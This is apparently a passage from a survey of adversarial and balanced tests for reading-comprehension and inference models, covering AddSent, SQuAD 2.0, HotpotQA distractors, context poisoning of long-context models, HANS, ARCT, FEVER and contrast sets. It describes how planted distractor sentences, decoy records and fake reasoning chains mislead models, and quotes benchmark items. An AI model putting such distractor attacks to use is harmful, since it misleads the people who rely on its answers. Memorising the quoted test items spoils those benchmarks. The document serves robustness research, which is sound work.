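
The added sentence doesn't answer the original question, because it is about another network and foreign distribution, but it repeats several of the question's words next to a proper name. The name matches the expected answer type only coarsely, since a park is not a division of a television network. A system that only looks for a name near "television distribution" would still accept it as the answer.

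Most distractors fit the question better. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage gives the answer, John Elway. The added sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A version of BiDAF that combines several trained copies answered correctly without this sentence but chose Jeff Dean with it.

### Sixteen systems and a group of people

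Jia and Liang used 1,000 random questions from SQuAD's development set. They also tried a milder variant, AddOneSent, which adds a randomly chosen approved sentence instead of the most damaging one. The table gives F1 scores.

| Who answered | Original passage | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen systems, average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Mnemonic Reader, the most robust system | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
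| BiDAF | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 |
| Logistic regression from the first SQuAD paper | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

People lost 13 points on AddSent, mostly through ordinary slips. AddSent counts the worst of up to five attempts, each by a different group of three people. If every group had a 5% chance of a slip, at least one of five groups would slip in $1-0.95^5\approx 23\%$ of cases. On AddOneSent, which involves only one attempt, people lost 3.4 points, while the systems lost 28.8 on average.

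The wrong answers confirm that the added sentences misled the systems. When one of the four systems that Jia and Liang studied closely switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. In a hand check of 100 of BiDAF's failures, only one added sentence could count as a real answer to the question.

The added sentence meant something different from the question, but the systems failed to react to the difference, a weakness that Jia and Liang call overstability. Adversarial examples for image classifiers usually exploit the opposite weakness, a sensitivity to changes too small for people to see.

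The systems were more accurate when the real evidence closely matched the question. Of the questions that BiDAF still got right, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. It also did better on short questions, where changing a single word leaves the added sentence with few words in common with the question. Context matching would be expected to produce both patterns.

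However, type and context matching can't explain all of the drop in performance that added sentences cause. In another test, Jia and Liang searched for the ten words, grammatical or not, that would most disrupt a particular system. Adding them lowered the average F1 of four systems from about 76 to 6.7. When the search was limited to common English words, the average still fell to 46.1, even though a string of common words hardly resembles an answer. AddSent's distractors combine the right answer type with the question's words and a similar sentence structure, so the fall from 75 to 36 doesn't measure how much the systems relied on type alone.

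These scores are now out of date. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, trained ELECTRA-base, a pretrained model about the same size as BERT, on ordinary SQuAD. It got 85.46% of the ordinary questions exactly right and 68.90% of the AddSent questions. This 17-point gap is much smaller than BiDAF's 41-point gap, but BiDAF's is in F1, so the two are not directly comparable.

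### Why retraining gave little protection

As a possible remedy, Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on passages with added sentences, leaving out the crowdworkers' corrections to save money. F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed the test superficially by putting the added sentence at the start of the passage and using different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". On this version, AddSentMod, the retrained system scored 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 of a system without the extra training. The retrained system seemed to have learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

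Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, replied that the method could work with better examples. The added sentences had introduced new cues into the training data, because the last sentence of an altered passage never held the answer and each answer type had only one fake answer. Their program, AddSentDiverse, inserts the added sentence at a random place in the passage and draws the fake answer from all SQuAD answers of the same type. They trained an extended version of BiDAF on three training sets, two of which had altered passages in 20% of their examples. The table gives F1 scores.

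| Test set | Trained on SQuAD only | With AddSent examples | With AddSentDiverse examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 84.65 | 83.76 | 83.49 |
| AddSent (sentence at the end) | 42.45 | 79.55 | 76.95 |
| Sentence at the start | 41.46 | 51.96 | 77.45 |
| Sentence at a random place | 40.48 | 59.03 | 76.02 |
| AddSentMod | 41.96 | 46.85 | 77.06 |

Training on the varied examples lowered the AddSent score slightly but protected the system nearly equally well wherever the added sentence appeared. Position was the more important of the two cues. The system already scored 73.65 on AddSentMod when trained with random positions and the old fake answers, and varying the answers added only about three points.

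Wang and Bansal also marked each word in the question or passage that had a synonym or antonym in the other. In a system trained with varied examples, this raised F1 on AddSent to 78.91. Without those examples, the marks raised F1 only from 42.45 to 44.60, probably because training on ordinary SQuAD rarely requires a system to distinguish "domestic" from "foreign".

The reply shows that the first attempt failed partly because of its training examples. The retrained system may still fail on other same-type distractors, because all the altered test sets change questions the way AddSent does, and the system may have learned to recognize that kind of change.

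Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report even better results from retraining, with 89.89% exact match on AddSent and 90.73% on ordinary SQuAD. These figures may be inflated, because their training mix included 10,570 ordinary SQuAD examples, exactly the number of questions in the development set. SQuAD's training set has 87,599. If the 10,570 examples were the development questions, the model had seen the test answers during training.

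### Questions that the passage does not answer

A distractor can also test a system when there is no correct answer. SQuAD 1.1 did not allow this test, so Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, created SQuAD 2.0 by adding 53,775 questions that a system should decline to answer.

Two design rules were meant to keep simple methods from spotting unanswerable questions. First, the question must be relevant to the passage, since otherwise a system could decline to answer whenever the two shared few words. Second, the passage must contain a plausible answer of the type the question asks for. If a question asks which company someone founded in 1992 and the passage mentions no company, a system can detect that there is no answer by type matching alone.

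Crowdworkers wrote up to five such questions for each paragraph. They were shown the paragraph's existing SQuAD questions as examples and had to highlight the plausible answer to each question they wrote.

One paragraph lists American conservation laws, including the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting ...", and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?"

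The expected answer type is the name of a treaty or law, and the passage has two such names. Both appear close to the words "1937 treaty", so matching on context could also lead a model to either one. The worker marked "Bald Eagle Protection Act" as the plausible answer. However, the names belong to the first and third items in a list of three, and the treaty is the second. The passage says what the treaty did but never names it.

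Many of the questions use relations of this kind. According to one sentence, researchers concluded in 2011 that a variant of *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death, and the question is "Who discovered Y. pestis?" The researchers' names are the right type of answer and appear near words from the question, but their finding was a different one.

### A distractor alone does not make a question hard

To find out whether human writers were necessary, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang compared their questions with two kinds a program can produce. The first kind is an existing question paired with another paragraph from the same article that shares words with it. The second is an existing question edited by rule, much as in the first step of AddSent, and kept with its original paragraph. They trained and tested three systems separately on each kind. In the test sets, the ratio of these questions to answerable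 ones was about one to one. The best system was DocQA with ELMo, a set of pretrained word representations. BNA is a version of BiDAF that can decline to answer. The table gives F1 scores.

| Source of the unanswerable questions | DocQA with ELMo | DocQA | BNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing questions with another paragraph | 83.0 | 79.2 | 76.6 |
| Edits by rule | 89.6 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| People | 67.6 | 64.8 | 62.6 |

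The best system scored not far above the roughly 50 that a system would get on the human-written questions by always declining to answer. Some of the difficulty could come from wrong labels, since 7 of a sample of 100 questions labeled unanswerable did have an answer in the passage. With half of the questions labeled unanswerable, such errors could lower a perfect reader's score by about 3.5 points, far less than the 15-point gap between the human-written questions and the next hardest kind.

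The rule-based edits were the easiest for every system, even though they leave a distractor of the right type in the passage. If a program changes "ABC" to "NBC" in a question, the passage still contains the answer to the old question, which has the right type and most of the right neighboring words. Such distractors had misled systems trained on ordinary SQuAD, but these systems had trained on thousands of the edits, which is probably why they found them easy. For example, they could learn that a question naming something missing from the passage usually has no answer. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

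A wrong answer of the expected type therefore blocks one shortcut, declining only when nothing in the passage has that type. The question is still easy if its wording offers another shortcut. Questions written by people varied more than those generated by rules. In the sample of 100 human-written questions, 41% swapped a name, number or date or used an antonym, as the rules do. Others added a condition that the passage never meets or asked for something it leaves open. These questions still contained cues, such as "n't" and "never", which occur mostly in unanswerable questions.

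The plausible answers were effective distractors. When the best system wrongly answered an unanswerable question, its answer was identical to the one the worker had highlighted in 54.9% of cases. People made far fewer errors overall, but when they wrongly answered such a question, they gave the highlighted answer in 46.4% of cases, so choosing a plausible answer is not in itself a sign of a shortcut.

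### Questions meant to need two paragraphs

Some datasets try to rule out simple matching by asking questions that require several steps. HotpotQA pairs each question with two Wikipedia paragraphs that the reader is supposed to combine, plus eight distractor paragraphs that share words with the question. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a version of BERT that reads each paragraph separately and so cannot combine two of them. It still reached an F1 of 67.08, while the best systems of the time scored just under 70.

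One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve was set up to protect. The reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call them pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can look for a former name there without learning anything about the reserve.

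Min and colleagues classified 100 of these linked questions by hand. For 35, the distractor paragraphs were too weak, mostly because only one paragraph matched the type of thing the question asked about. Another 26 contained more information than a reader needed, 8 required only one step, 27 required both paragraphs, and 4 had faulty answers. People could also skip a step, scoring an F1 of 82.06 without one of the two intended paragraphs, compared with 87.37 when they had all ten.

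Better distractors seemed to be the solution. For each question, Min and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia paragraphs that shared words with it and kept the eight in which their model was most confident of finding an answer. In a stricter version, they first removed paragraphs whose type of subject matched neither of the two intended paragraphs, such as a place when both were about people. The table gives F1 scores for the single-paragraph model.

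| Distractor paragraphs in the test | Trained with original distractors | Trained with misleading distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Misleading | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Misleading and of the same type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

Distractors of the same type as the correct answer hurt the original model most, but retraining recovered most of the loss. A retrained BiDAF might have learned to read AddSent passages more carefully, but this model could not combine paragraphs before or after retraining, so its recovery cannot reflect the reasoning that the questions were supposed to test. Even with the new distractors, single paragraphs still contained enough information for the model to find answers. *MuSiQue* (2021) instead builds long questions out of short ones so that each step needs the answer to the one before.

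Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, repeated this kind of test with language models not specifically trained on HotpotQA. Paragraphs from an older attack, worded like the question, did not lower the scores of Llama-2 or Mixtral. The researchers then had GPT-4 write pairs of paragraphs that form a complete but irrelevant reasoning chain. For a question about the seating capacity of the arena where a hockey team played its home games, one fake paragraph says the team played its playoff games in another arena, and a second gives that arena's capacity.

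These chains lowered F1 by 12 to 24 points for Llama-2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5, and by 14 points for GPT-4 in the hardest setting, with four fake paragraphs. Fake paragraphs that gave only a wrong final answer of the right type, without the first link of the chain, lowered the scores of the four models in that comparison less. GPT-3.5, for example, lost 16 points instead of 24. A smaller model trained on HotpotQA showed the reverse pattern and lost more when all the fake paragraphs resembled the one with the answer.

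### Language models in 2025 and 2026

More recent models can still pick the wrong item from many similar ones. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 short records, one of which answered the question. They varied the other 299 but kept the total length at about 20,000 tokens.

| The other records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
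|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 100% | 100% |
| Same subject area, different attribute | 100% | 100% |
| Same format, different entities | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Entities with the same surname | 100% | 98.3% |

Records on the same topic as the right one did not lower scores. The largest drop came from records that followed its template and so contained similar-looking values in similar contexts. The samples are small, and only Claude's 11-point drop is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 22.2 points). A third model, Gemma 3, seemed to follow the same pattern, but 96% of requests to it failed.

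Ghaffari and colleagues offer a simple mathematical reason why many distractors are worse than one. Suppose each of $N$ distractors independently gets a score for how well it fits the question, and the right record loses out if any of these scores is too high. If a single distractor stays below that level with probability $q$, all of them do with probability $q^N$. The expected accuracy $A_N$ then obeys

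$$A_N \le a_0+(1-a_0)\,q^N,$$

where $a_0$ is the most accuracy the model can have when the right record loses out. With $q=0.999$ and $N=300$, $q^N$ is only about 0.74, so even distractors that are almost always harmless can add up.

There is little evidence for this formula. GPT-4o found a fact among 100 sentences in all ten trials, and in eight of ten among 300, 500 or 1,000 sentences. The formula predicts a steady decline, but accuracy dropped once and then stayed level. All the wrong answers, however, were decoys the researchers had planted. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) also found that changing one search result into a distractor consistently lowered accuracy. Some of these distractors negate the real evidence but keep nearly all of its names and structure.

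Language models still struggled with unanswerable questions in 2025. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 models from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on how often they declined to answer when they should have. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they came from. Many of these datasets contain other kinds of unanswerable question, such as those with false premises, so the averages are weak evidence about same-type distractors.

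Models may contain more information about whether a question is answerable than their replies show. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict answerability from the internal states of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One version of the training data kept the original passages for the unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions, and the other left those passages blank.

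The classifiers did better when trained on the original passages than on blank ones. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question at random, Qwen's classifier ranked them correctly 94.7% of the time with the original passages and 92.3% with blank ones. For Gemma, the figures were 93.4% and 90.4%. This fits the 2018 finding that how people construct unanswerable questions matters, though a blank passage differs from a related one in length as well as content. When the researchers used the classifiers to veto the models' answers, those trained on the original passages gave an F1 score 2 to 4 points higher but let through more answers to unanswerable questions.

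The strongest models now score about as well as people on SQuAD 2.0. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) tested several models on 10,000 of the dataset's validation questions. The first two rows of the table are for models not trained on the task, and the last two show the effect of training on it.

| Model | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.66% |
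| Llama 3 8B, before and after training on the task | 56.88% → 90.94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before and after training on the task | 71.39% → 94.24% |

People score 86.83% on the official test set, which contains different questions. The small Llama model probably doesn't read better than Claude or Gemini. Training on the task also teaches a model where SQuAD's annotators tend to start and end an answer, and perhaps which wordings signal an unanswerable question.

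Exact match also counts some good answers as wrong. Sekharan and colleagues used another language model to grade the answers that exact match had rejected, giving it the passage and the question but not the reference answers. It accepted more than 90% of the answers that Claude and Gemini had given to questions labeled unanswerable. Counting the accepted answers as correct raises both models' overall scores to about 98 out of 100.

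Some of these labels are probably wrong, as 7% were in the 2018 sample. But Sekharan and colleagues do not treat the disagreements as proof of errors in the data, and a language model used as a judge could wrongly accept the same plausible answers as the models it judges. People would have to reread the disputed questions to settle which labels are wrong.

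## Balanced test sets: what balance means and how models fail on them

A test set is balanced for a cue if the cue does not predict the answer in that set. Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and a cue points to the right one in 90% of the training items. The table compares a model that always follows the cue with one that follows it on half of the items and works out the rest with 80% accuracy.

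| Test set | Items where the cue is right | Always follows the cue | Follows it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Reversed | 10% | 10% | 45% |

In general, if a model follows the cue on a share $s$ of the items and otherwise answers correctly with probability $a$, its accuracy on a test set where the cue is right for a share $p$ of the items is

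$$A(p)=sp+(1-s)a.$$

Going from the random split to the balanced set lowers accuracy by $0.4s$, which is 20 points for the second model. The balanced score by itself doesn't show how much a model relies on the cue, because a model that ignored the cue and got 65% of all items right would have the same score. Separate scores for the two halves of the balanced set are more informative. The second model gets 90% right where the cue is right and 40% where the cue is wrong, and the difference is exactly the share of items on which it follows the cue:

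$$A(1)-A(0)=s.$$

This works only if the two halves are otherwise equally hard, which is often doubtful in real tests.

### Should any single word predict the label?

Balancing a test set for one cue leaves other cues in place. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a much stricter standard, under which no simple feature may predict the label on its own. If $x_i$ marks the presence of a word, $p(y\mid x_i)$ should be the same for every label $y$. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems and argue that language understanding should be tested on such tasks, because meaning comes from how words combine. The word "amazing" makes a film review more likely to be positive, but a competent reader knows it can also be negated or sarcastic. Gardner and colleagues accept that this correlation is useful for sorting reviews, but object to it when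 the aim is to test whether a machine understands the reviews.

To explain how real datasets come to violate the condition, they use a simple model of selection. A writer thinks of examples from an unbiased source with two labels. Whenever an example contains the word but has the less expected label, the writer discards it with probability $r$ and thinks of another. Of two such examples, one with each label, the writer keeps on average 1 and $1-r$, so the expected label's share is

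$$p(y\mid x_i)=\frac{1}{1+(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With $r=0.5$, the word predicts the label two times out of three. This share does not depend on how many examples the writer produces, so collecting more data in the same way does not reduce it.

Their test for a violation compares the observed share $\hat p$ of a label among the $n$ occurrences of a word with the share $p_0$ expected without bias:

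$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

SNLI has three labels, so $p_0=1/3$. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words and divided their significance level of 0.01 by that number, which puts the threshold at a $z$ of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times exceeds it if more than about 57% of its occurrences have the same label, but 36% is enough for a word that occurs 10,000 times. At 36%, the PMI would be only about 0.1 bits, so the word would rank low by PMI. The words with the highest $z$ included "for" and "to" with the neutral label and "there" and "near" with entailment.

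A high $z$ is strong evidence of a correlation, but the correlation may be weak. Since $z$ grows with the square root of $n$, a large enough dataset will fail the test for almost any word that is even slightly imbalanced. Under Gardner and colleagues' model of selection, the bias stays the same as a dataset grows and only the number of detectable deviations increases, although they say that larger datasets deviate more from the standard.

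Weak cues may still influence a model. Gardner and colleagues tested an ALBERT model (a compact relative of BERT) trained on SNLI, giving it a single word as one sentence and leaving the other blank. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. On average, ALBERT gave the label a higher probability for the high-$z$ words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that such inputs are very unnatural, so the result may not carry over to whole sentences.

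### Words that ought to matter

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that ordinary language violates the condition even without any bias in how people collect the data. His example is a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. Suppose half of the reviews are positive, and reviewers state their opinion directly nine times out of ten:

| Wording | Share of positive reviews | Share of negative reviews |
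|---|---|---|
| is delicious | 90% | 0% |
| isn't disappointing | 10% | 0% |
| is disappointing | 0% | 90% |
| isn't delicious | 0% | 10% |

The word "isn't" occurs in 10% of both positive and negative reviews, so it doesn't predict whether a review is positive. But 90% of the reviews containing "delicious" are positive. Removing this correlation without making "isn't" predictive would require half of the positive reviews to call the food "not disappointing" and half of the negative ones to call it "not delicious". Each additional rule in the grammar adds more such conditions, so Eisenstein expects that real text will almost never meet them all.

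The condition also doesn't account for whether changing a word would change the label, which matters for reliability. If reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts praise, but replacing one dish with the other leaves the opinion unchanged. In the perfectly balanced version of the grammar, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts anything alone, yet changing either one reverses the opinion. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features like "pizza", which predict the label but do not affect it. Identifying them requires knowledge of the task as well as word counts.

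Joshi, Pan and He (2022) make a similar distinction with two probabilities in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, but the word "not" can be necessary without being sufficient. In one of their examples, the premise is that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time", and the hypothesis that it "will not grow" is a contradiction. The word "not" is necessary here because nobody could tell what the label should be if a blank replaced it. It is not sufficient, because many sentences with "not" are true.

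They consider most of the cues that researchers have studied in language data, including word overlap, to be of this second kind. They tested the consequence on RoBERTa by gradually removing information from its internal representations. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap fell substantially as they removed information about word overlap. Removing information about a meaningless "!!" that they had planted in the data made little difference.

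Both objections are compatible with balancing a test set for "not" in the hypothesis. SNLI clearly fails the condition for negation. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation is associated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text from more natural conditions. In a balanced set, the caption about two dogs running through a field could appear with "The dogs are not asleep", which is entailed, "The dogs are not hungry", which is neutral, and "The dogs are not outdoors", which is a contradiction. With equal numbers of each, "not" alone would not help predict the label, but a model that ignored the word would get the first and last wrong.

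The condition is therefore a reasonable standard for a test set when the word is "not", as long as nobody takes it to mean that a model should ignore the word. It is harder to defend for "delicious", because reviews balanced for that word would hardly resemble anything people write. Which words to balance depends on the purpose of the test, since, as Eisenstein points out, neither the condition nor his causal criterion gives a reason to treat negation differently from adjectives.

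### HANS: when every word of the hypothesis is in the premise

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a balanced test for models trained on MNLI. HANS targets three rules for predicting entailment, and each rule after the first is a special case of the one above it. The last column shows how many MNLI training examples agree with each rule and how many contradict it.

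| Rule: predict entailment if the hypothesis | Where the rule fails | For and against in MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 and 261 |
| is an unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" | 1,274 and 72 |
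| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" | 1,004 and 58 |

The overlap rule is right for 89% of the MNLI examples it applies to, just under the 90% in the opening calculation. The 261 exceptions may do little to stop a model from learning the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model can get these right by using negation as a second cue and still apply the overlap rule to everything else.

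McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS from templates, and in half of them the premise entails the hypothesis. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being implausible, as it could reject "The book read the student". Where a template depended on an unusual use of a verb, they used only verbs that appear in that construction at least 50 times in MNLI. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment.

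They tested four models. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM processes words in sequence, and SPINN receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence.

| Model | MNLI test set | Lexical overlap, entailed | Lexical overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
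| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT was right on about 55% of HANS overall, which is close to chance, but it got 97% of the entailed pairs right and only 12% of the others. If the two halves were otherwise equally hard, this gap would mean that BERT was following the rules on about 85% of the pairs.

Human results suggest that the two halves of HANS are about equally hard. Crowdworkers labeled 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs correctly. Their overall accuracy was 76%, well below the 92% that crowdworkers reach on MNLI, but three linguists who did not know the dataset averaged 97%.

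BERT's accuracy varied with sentence structure. It was right in 39% of cases like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". It was never right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. Other research had found that BERT can tell subjects from objects. BERT also scored close to 100% on HANS after training on extra examples from the same templates. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training on MNLI had done too little to make BERT use this ability.

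Joshi and colleagues question how much of the failure is due to the overlap rule. They compared HANS with MNLI's own non-entailed examples in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise:

| Model | Non-entailed pairs in HANS | Non-entailed, high-overlap pairs in MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

If high overlap alone made a model predict entailment, it should do badly on both sets. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to grammar. HANS requires a model to understand passives and adverbs such as "probably" in positions that are rare in MNLI. Changing the label while keeping the overlap requires changing something else, and the score then also depends on how well the model handles that other change.

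The MNLI figures have the opposite weakness. Their non-entailed pairs come from the same writers as the training data and may contain other helpful cues, such as the negation in "I don't care". A hypothesis can also include a new word that may reveal the label. BERT probably relies on overlap, since it failed on even the simplest swaps, but 85% is likely an overestimate for ordinary sentences.

### Arguments with the claim reversed

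The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task has a cue in the answer options. Each item consists of a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are assumptions that would connect the reason to a conclusion. A system has to pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all other search engines do.

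In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) were surprised that the best of 20 training runs of BERT got 77% of the test items right, only three points below untrained people. The word "not" occurs in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of all items, and that warrant is the right one in 61% of those cases. A version of BERT given only the warrants, without the rest of the argument, scored up to 71%.

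The wrong warrants make it easy to balance the dataset, because each one makes the reason support the opposite claim. If all search engines redirect to Google, people can't really avoid it, and Google does look like a harmful monopoly. Niven and Kao therefore added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the originally wrong warrant as the right answer. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so the warrants alone, including cues such as "not", no longer predict the answer.

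| Version of BERT | Best run, original test | Best run, balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Whole item | 77.0% | 53.3% |
| Warrants only | 71.2% | 50.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0% | 50.2% |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2% | 51.8% |

Niven and Kao conclude that cues account for BERT's entire original score and that BERT had learned nothing about arguments. They base this partly on adding up the gains from each input. BERT scored 71% with the warrants alone, and adding the reasons raised this by four points and adding the claims by two, which makes 77%. This argument is weak because it uses the best run for each input. The median run scored 67.5% with only the warrants and 57.4% with the reasons as well, so the extra cues did not help consistently. The word "not" also can't be the main explanation for the test score, because it indicates the right warrant only 52% of the time in the test set.

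The balanced result is much stronger evidence, because a model that had learned to connect reasons with claims should have kept some of its advantage. But BERT had only 1,210 training examples, and five of the 20 runs failed to learn even the training set properly. The experiment shows that BERT had not learned the task from this dataset, but it doesn't show what BERT could learn from more data.

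According to the paper's text, the models in this test were trained on the original items, although a caption describes the training data as adversarial. The difference matters because models trained on items with negated claims did score above chance. Niven and Kao attribute the higher scores to cues that involve the claim and the warrant together. Balancing the warrants did not remove these cues, much as Feng and colleagues' pairs of code words remained predictive when neither word was predictive alone.

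### Fact-checking in groups of four

FEVER is a dataset for fact verification, where a system decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT could label 61.7% of the claims correctly without any evidence, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. Annotators had produced false claims by altering true ones, often with a negation. In the training data, evidence refutes 83% of the claims containing "did not" and 90% of those containing "yet to".

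Some of the score could come from world knowledge that helps a model identify false claims. To estimate how much, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only model twice, once with word embeddings pretrained on a large body of text and once with random ones. Accuracy was 57.3% with the pretrained embeddings and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of the model's advantage over guessing did not depend on prior knowledge of words.

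For their balanced test, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each original pair, stating a contrary fact:

| | Evidence: Tim Roth is an English actor | Evidence: Tim Roth is an American actor |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor** | Supports | Refutes |
| **Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor** | Refutes | Supports |

Every claim and every piece of evidence occurs once with each label, so neither alone predicts the label. The test set expands 239 original pairs to 956. Two people who labeled 285 of the pairs agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time.

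| Model | FEVER development set | Generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN, the best system in FEVER's competition | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

These scores are further from pure cue-following than they look. A rule that uses only the claim would score 50% on the complete set, which is balanced, but the scores are for generated pairs. If that means the three new pairs in each group, a claim-only rule that got the original pair right would be wrong when the same claim is paired with the new evidence. It would get one of the two pairs with the new claim right, and so score 33%. Scores of 56% to 59% would then mean that the models used the evidence to some extent.

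The new evidence also contains false statements. BERT trained on Wikipedia before FEVER and may have stored the fact that Tim Roth is English. If it labels the American version of the claim as refuted regardless of the evidence, it could be relying on this stored knowledge rather than the claim's wording. Schuster and colleagues want the test to catch both kinds of reliance, because facts change. For example, the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon was true until she won it in July 2019.

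### Contrast sets

All of these tests target cues that their makers had already identified. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends a method that doesn't need a list of cues. A dataset's makers take some of its test items and change each one slightly, usually so that the right answer changes too. For example, in a sentence about an officer whose career took a normal course "once" NASA had picked her as an astronaut, replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of events. The rest of the item stays the same, including any cues that nobody has noticed.

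Such edits change the answer, unlike AddSent's, which change only the passage. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* calls tests that change the answer sensitivity tests and those that preserve it invariance tests. A model usually fails a sensitivity test by reacting too little and an invariance test by reacting to irrelevant changes. AddSent is an exception because it is an invariance test that exposed insensitivity.

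Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, including film reviews, reading comprehension and questions about images. For many of them, making about 1,000 items took roughly one person-week. Models were up to 25% less accurate on these sets than on the original test items, although nobody had chosen the edits to fool a particular model. The researchers advise against consulting a model while editing, because the test would then reflect that model's weaknesses.

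They also propose a stricter score, consistency, which counts a group of related items as correct only if the model gets all of them right. For example, each group might contain an original item and an edited version with the opposite label. A rule based on a cue that the edit leaves in place gives the same answer to both, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 0%. Random guessing between the two labels has the same accuracy but a consistency of 25%, so consistency can distinguish following a cue from guessing.

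A contrast set is not necessarily balanced. Suppose a cue is right for a share $p$ of the original items, and the edits leave the cue in place but flip the label with probability $f$. The cue is then right for a share

$$p(1-f)+(1-p)f$$

of the edited items. With $p=0.9$ and $f=0.5$, this is 50%, and the edited items are balanced. With $f=1$, it is 10%, so they form a reversed test set, and only the originals and edits together are balanced.

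In 2021, Gardner and colleagues reached the same conclusion under strong assumptions about how people edit, and checked two contrast sets with the $z$-test. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, 43% of the edits that the median word appeared in flipped the label. Many words predicted the answer in the original questions, but almost none did in the edited ones. In the other set, made from film reviews, every edit flipped the label, and words predicted the label about as strongly after editing as before.

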